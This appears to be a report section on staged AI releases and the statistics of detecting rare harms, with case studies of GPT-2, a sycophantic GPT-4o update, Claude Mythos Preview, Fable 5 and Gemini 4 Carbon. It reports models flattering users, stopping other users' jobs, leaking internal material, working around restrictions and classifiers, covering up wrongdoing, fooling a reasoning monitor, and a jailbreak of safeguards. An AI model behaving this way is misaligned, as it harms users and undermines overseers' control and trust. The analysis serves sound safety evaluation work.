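Suppose a developer is releasing an agent that works on people's computers, and the severe harm is permanently losing all of a user's files. The developer tolerates an expected 30 cases per stage, notices half of all cases and learns of those within days. The first stage has 30,000 users, based on the 3,000 clean tests. Because sH/3 is 5, each later stage can have up to five times the total exposure so far. Each stage lasts one month, and earlier users keep their access.

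| Stage | Users with access | Total user-months by the end | 95% upper bound if the developer notices no case | Chance of noticing a one-in-a-million harm during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 200 in a million | 1.5% |
| 2 | 150,000 | 180,000 | 33 in a million | 7% |
| 3 | 900,000 | 1.08 million | 5.6 in a million | 36% |
| 4 | 5.4 million | 6.48 million | 0.93 in a million | 93% |
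| 5 | 32.4 million | 38.9 million | 0.15 in a million | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 194 million | 233 million | 0.026 in a million | over 99.99% |
| 7 | 1 billion | 1.23 billion | 0.005 in a million | over 99.99% |

The developer also sets these rules before launch:

- **One confirmed loss of all files:** Halt the release and return every user to the previous version within a day.
- **Too many blocked attempts:** Count the times a confirmation screen stops the agent from deleting everything. If the previous version would have made ten such attempts in the first month, pause when Wald's test raises an alarm, at 12 attempts halfway through the month or 19 by the end. Recalculate μ for each later stage.
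- **Weak monitoring:** Plant 20 artificial cases in each stage and do not proceed unless staff find at least 15. That result supports a sensitivity of at least 50% with 95% confidence.
- **A retrained model or new tool:** Start again at stage 1 with a separate cohort, and leave everyone else on the old version.
- **A failed rollback drill:** Add no users until the developer can complete a rollback within a day.

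If the agent has a fault that occurs once per million user-months, the developer will probably discover it in stage 3 or 4. On average, two users will have lost their files by then, and a one-day lag in stage 4 would add about 0.2 cases.

Suppose the first noticed case comes halfway through stage 4, after 3.78 million user-months, and the developer cannot find the cause. With the constant for one event, 4.74, the growth rule would still allow a next stage 3.2 times as large as all past exposure, or 12 million user-months. But the best estimate of the harm rate is now 0.53 in a million, or about 530 cases a month among one billion users. The developer should therefore stop expanding the release until it has fixed the fault, even though the next stage alone would stay within the limit.

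The schedule takes six months to reach full release. A developer that replaced its model every six weeks and restarted the schedule each time would never get past stage 2. If harm took two months to appear, each stage would have to last longer, and the developer could calculate the bound only from use at least two months old.

For a catastrophe, the developer might set H at 0.01. The same tests would then justify a first cohort of only ten people for a month, and each later stage could add no more than 0.17% to total exposure.

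## Checking what past AI releases could have detected

The questions a developer asks when planning a release also apply to past releases: who had access, how many people had it and for how long, which harms the developer could have noticed, what rate of harm the results ruled out, and what harms appeared later. The table covers four limited releases. The developers' announcements don't give the number of individual users, so the exposures are ranges based on assumptions. The bounds on harm rates hold only if the developer would have noticed every case.

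| Release | Who had access first | Time before wider release | Assumed exposure, in user-months | 95% upper bound if no case occurred, per million user-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smaller versions, 2019 | Anyone | Nine months | 90,000 to 9 million | 33 to 0.33 |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A small number of ChatGPT users | Unpublished, assumed to be one week | 115,000 to 1.15 million | 26 to 2.6 |
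| Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | About 50 organisations at first | Nine weeks | 1,000 to 100,000 | 3,000 to 30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October to November 2026 | Selected cybersecurity defenders | About two weeks | 100 to 10,000 | 30,000 to 300 |

The assumptions are that 10,000 to one million people used the smaller versions of GPT-2 at any time, that 0.1% to 1% of ChatGPT's users tested the GPT-4o update, that each of the first 50 organisations had 10 to 1,000 people using Mythos Preview, and that 200 to 20,000 people used Gemini 4 Carbon.

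### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a text generator, by model size instead of number of users. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version once it was released. Four research organisations worked with OpenAI to study the model, including the largest version before its release.

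According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI staged the release because it feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Staging gave researchers time to study each version before a stronger one came out, and gave the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

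To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Solaiman and colleagues thought that highly skilled groups, such as those backed by states, were the most likely to have the means and motivation to misuse GPT-2, and also the hardest to observe. Detection sensitivity was therefore lowest for these groups. If OpenAI would have noticed only 1% of cases, the bounds in the table rise to between 33 and 3,300 per million user-months.

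Software that detects AI-generated text could not fill this gap. In August, OpenAI estimated that existing methods had an accuracy in the low to mid-90s per cent, and thought that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. If one article in 1,000 were AI-generated, and a detector correctly classified 95% of AI-generated articles and 95% of human-written ones, 98% of its alerts would be false.

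A clean record for the smaller versions was also weak evidence about the full one, which could write more convincingly. Releasing the versions in order of size did let researchers measure how credibility changed as the model grew. When a team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. The scores were reasonable evidence of how much more convincing its text would be, but they gave no information about how many people would misuse it.

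Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but did not estimate how often this happened. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so its release schedule did not fully control when others could get a similar model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A limited test of OpenAI's GPT-4o update missed a fault even though it was common. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

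Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

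A larger A/B test could have made the mistake more likely. Suppose 52% of users preferred the new version's answers. Increasing the test from 10,000 comparisons to one million would shrink the margin of error from about one percentage point to about 0.1 points. OpenAI would have been more confident that people liked the answers, but still wouldn't have learned that the answers were bad for them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded.

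With a suitable measure, a small sample would have been enough to detect an increase in sycophancy. For example, if the share of sycophantic answers had risen from 5% to 10%, reliable graders who read 1,000 answers from each version would have had about a 99% chance of detecting the increase.

Wider use did reveal the problem through other signals. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

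OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had the update from Friday to Tuesday, the exposure was about 67 million user-months. A severe harm with a rate of one per million user-months would have occurred about 67 times, even though OpenAI responded fairly quickly.

OpenAI said it would now let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users give direct feedback. Such feedback should help with faults that annoy people, but it may work less well for flattery, which users in the A/B test seemed to enjoy.

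### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

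The programme gave defenders time. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and attackers with those models cannot use flaws fixed before then. But Anthropic also reported that people were finding flaws faster than they could verify and fix them, so the number found overstates the protection gained so far.

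The programme provided little evidence about misuse by the public, because the partners were vetted and Anthropic's classifiers monitored their requests without blocking any.

The partners may not have been the only users. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders had been using the model since its release. They reportedly had access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. If the report is correct, a count of approved users would have left out the people whose behaviour was hardest to predict.

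Anthropic learned more about accidental failures from its own staff's use of the model. Before staff could use an early version widely, a small group tested it for 24 hours with about a dozen kinds of assessment and found no reason to hold it back. Internal use began on 24 February, and by the report on 7 April Anthropic had observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one test job and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic changed the model's training in response.

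If "a few dozen" means 36, the whole company averaged less than one incident a day. A group that used the model 2% as much would have had a 98% chance of seeing none in a day of ordinary use. The 24-hour test deliberately looked for trouble, which should have made incidents easier to find, but it still missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic said that many of these were so rare that finding them required a large number of transcripts, and that a small group could not use the model in as many settings as a wider release would. Very long sessions were also difficult to imitate in its automated tests.

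A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind, but Anthropic did not publish the pilot's size. If the partners used the model 1% as much as the staff did, 0.36 incidents would be expected at the same rate, and there would be a 70% chance of none. With 10% as much use, the chance of none would be only 3%. Without knowing the pilot's size, outsiders can't tell whether its result means very little or quite a lot.

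### The public release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is a newer model of the same class with added safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed.

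One week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed strong enough safeguards for such a release. The evidence for the new safeguards came from red-teaming. In an outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding faults, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. By the rule of three, testers of the same skill could still find up to three per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, attackers around the world would find 300 in 100,000 hours. The calculation is rough, because attackers build on their earlier progress. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

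Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way around the safeguards. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor, since several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Project Glasswing could not have revealed the weakness, because the version its partners used did not block requests.

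The three days of public use provided far more exposure than the nine weeks of vetted use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number of people who could have used Fable 5, not the number who did. If between 10 million and 200 million people used it for three days, the exposure was between one million and 20 million user-months. For an accident that Anthropic would always notice at once, three days without a case would give an upper bound on the rate of 3 per million user-months with 10 million users, or 0.15 per million with 200 million.

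Three days would be too short to reveal most serious misuse, since victims may take weeks to discover an attack. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, which should help it connect suspicious requests across sessions. But if a victim discovers an attack two months later, the records will usually be gone. The number of blocked requests doesn't measure misuse, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but at that rate 100 million sessions could still include up to five million with interventions.

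### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google followed a similar sequence with Gemini 4 Carbon. In late October 2026, it gave the model to cybersecurity companies, according to *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026). About two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

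Two weeks is enough for defenders to start looking for flaws, but Solaiman notes that substantial research on the social effects of a release generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. With the exposures assumed in the table, the first stage had a 0.01% to 1% chance of including a harm that occurs once per million user-months.

The second stage was also selective. Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). In Google Search, they also had to be at least 18 and faced daily limits. A month without serious problems among these subscribers would be little evidence about harms among teenagers using a free version.

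### Counts and rates that developers publish

Anthropic publishes some rates of rare misbehaviour, but usually without the counts needed to calculate a confidence bound. It reported that Mythos Preview, during internal use, tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 showed behaviour such as working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

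Such small percentages can add up over many completions. If an agent produces 1,000 completions a month for one programmer, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt to get around restrictions, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one attempt that month.

Readers can sometimes infer the minimum number of transcripts a developer screened. Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview clearly covered up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. Since Anthropic found at least one case, it must have screened more than a million transcripts.

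The most complete count comes from tests rather than a release. In several cybersecurity tests, a faulty setup connected Claude models to the real internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

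The incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 in 100,000, while four in 481 million is about 8 in a billion, roughly 2,600 times lower. The higher rate is a better guide to the danger of a test that might have internet access, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of such access. Neither rate would predict future incidents well, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside company, so they were not independent, and correcting the setup should prevent most repetitions.

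The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but limited evidence of its sensitivity. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. The company's audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

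### A checklist for claims of no serious problems

When a developer says that a limited release found no serious problems, a reader can ask:

1. **How much use was there?** Look for the number of users, the length of the release and the amount of use per person. "Trusted partners" is not a count.
2. **Who was missing?** Compare the first users with the people who will get access next, including minors, people in distress and speakers of other languages.
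3. **What counted as serious?** The developer should have defined this before launch.
4. **Would the developer have noticed?** Ask what share of planted cases the monitoring found. High user ratings do not answer this question.
5. **Was there enough time?** The release should have lasted longer than the harm takes to develop and become visible.
6. **Was it the same system?** Check whether the next users will get the same model, safeguards and tools.
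7. **What rate remains possible?** Divide 3 by the exposure times the sensitivity, then multiply by the exposure planned for the next stage. The result is the number of cases that the clean record has not ruled out.
8. **Could the release have tested misuse?** Estimate how many capable attackers had access. If the expected number is below three, the clean record sets no upper limit on how often such attackers would succeed.
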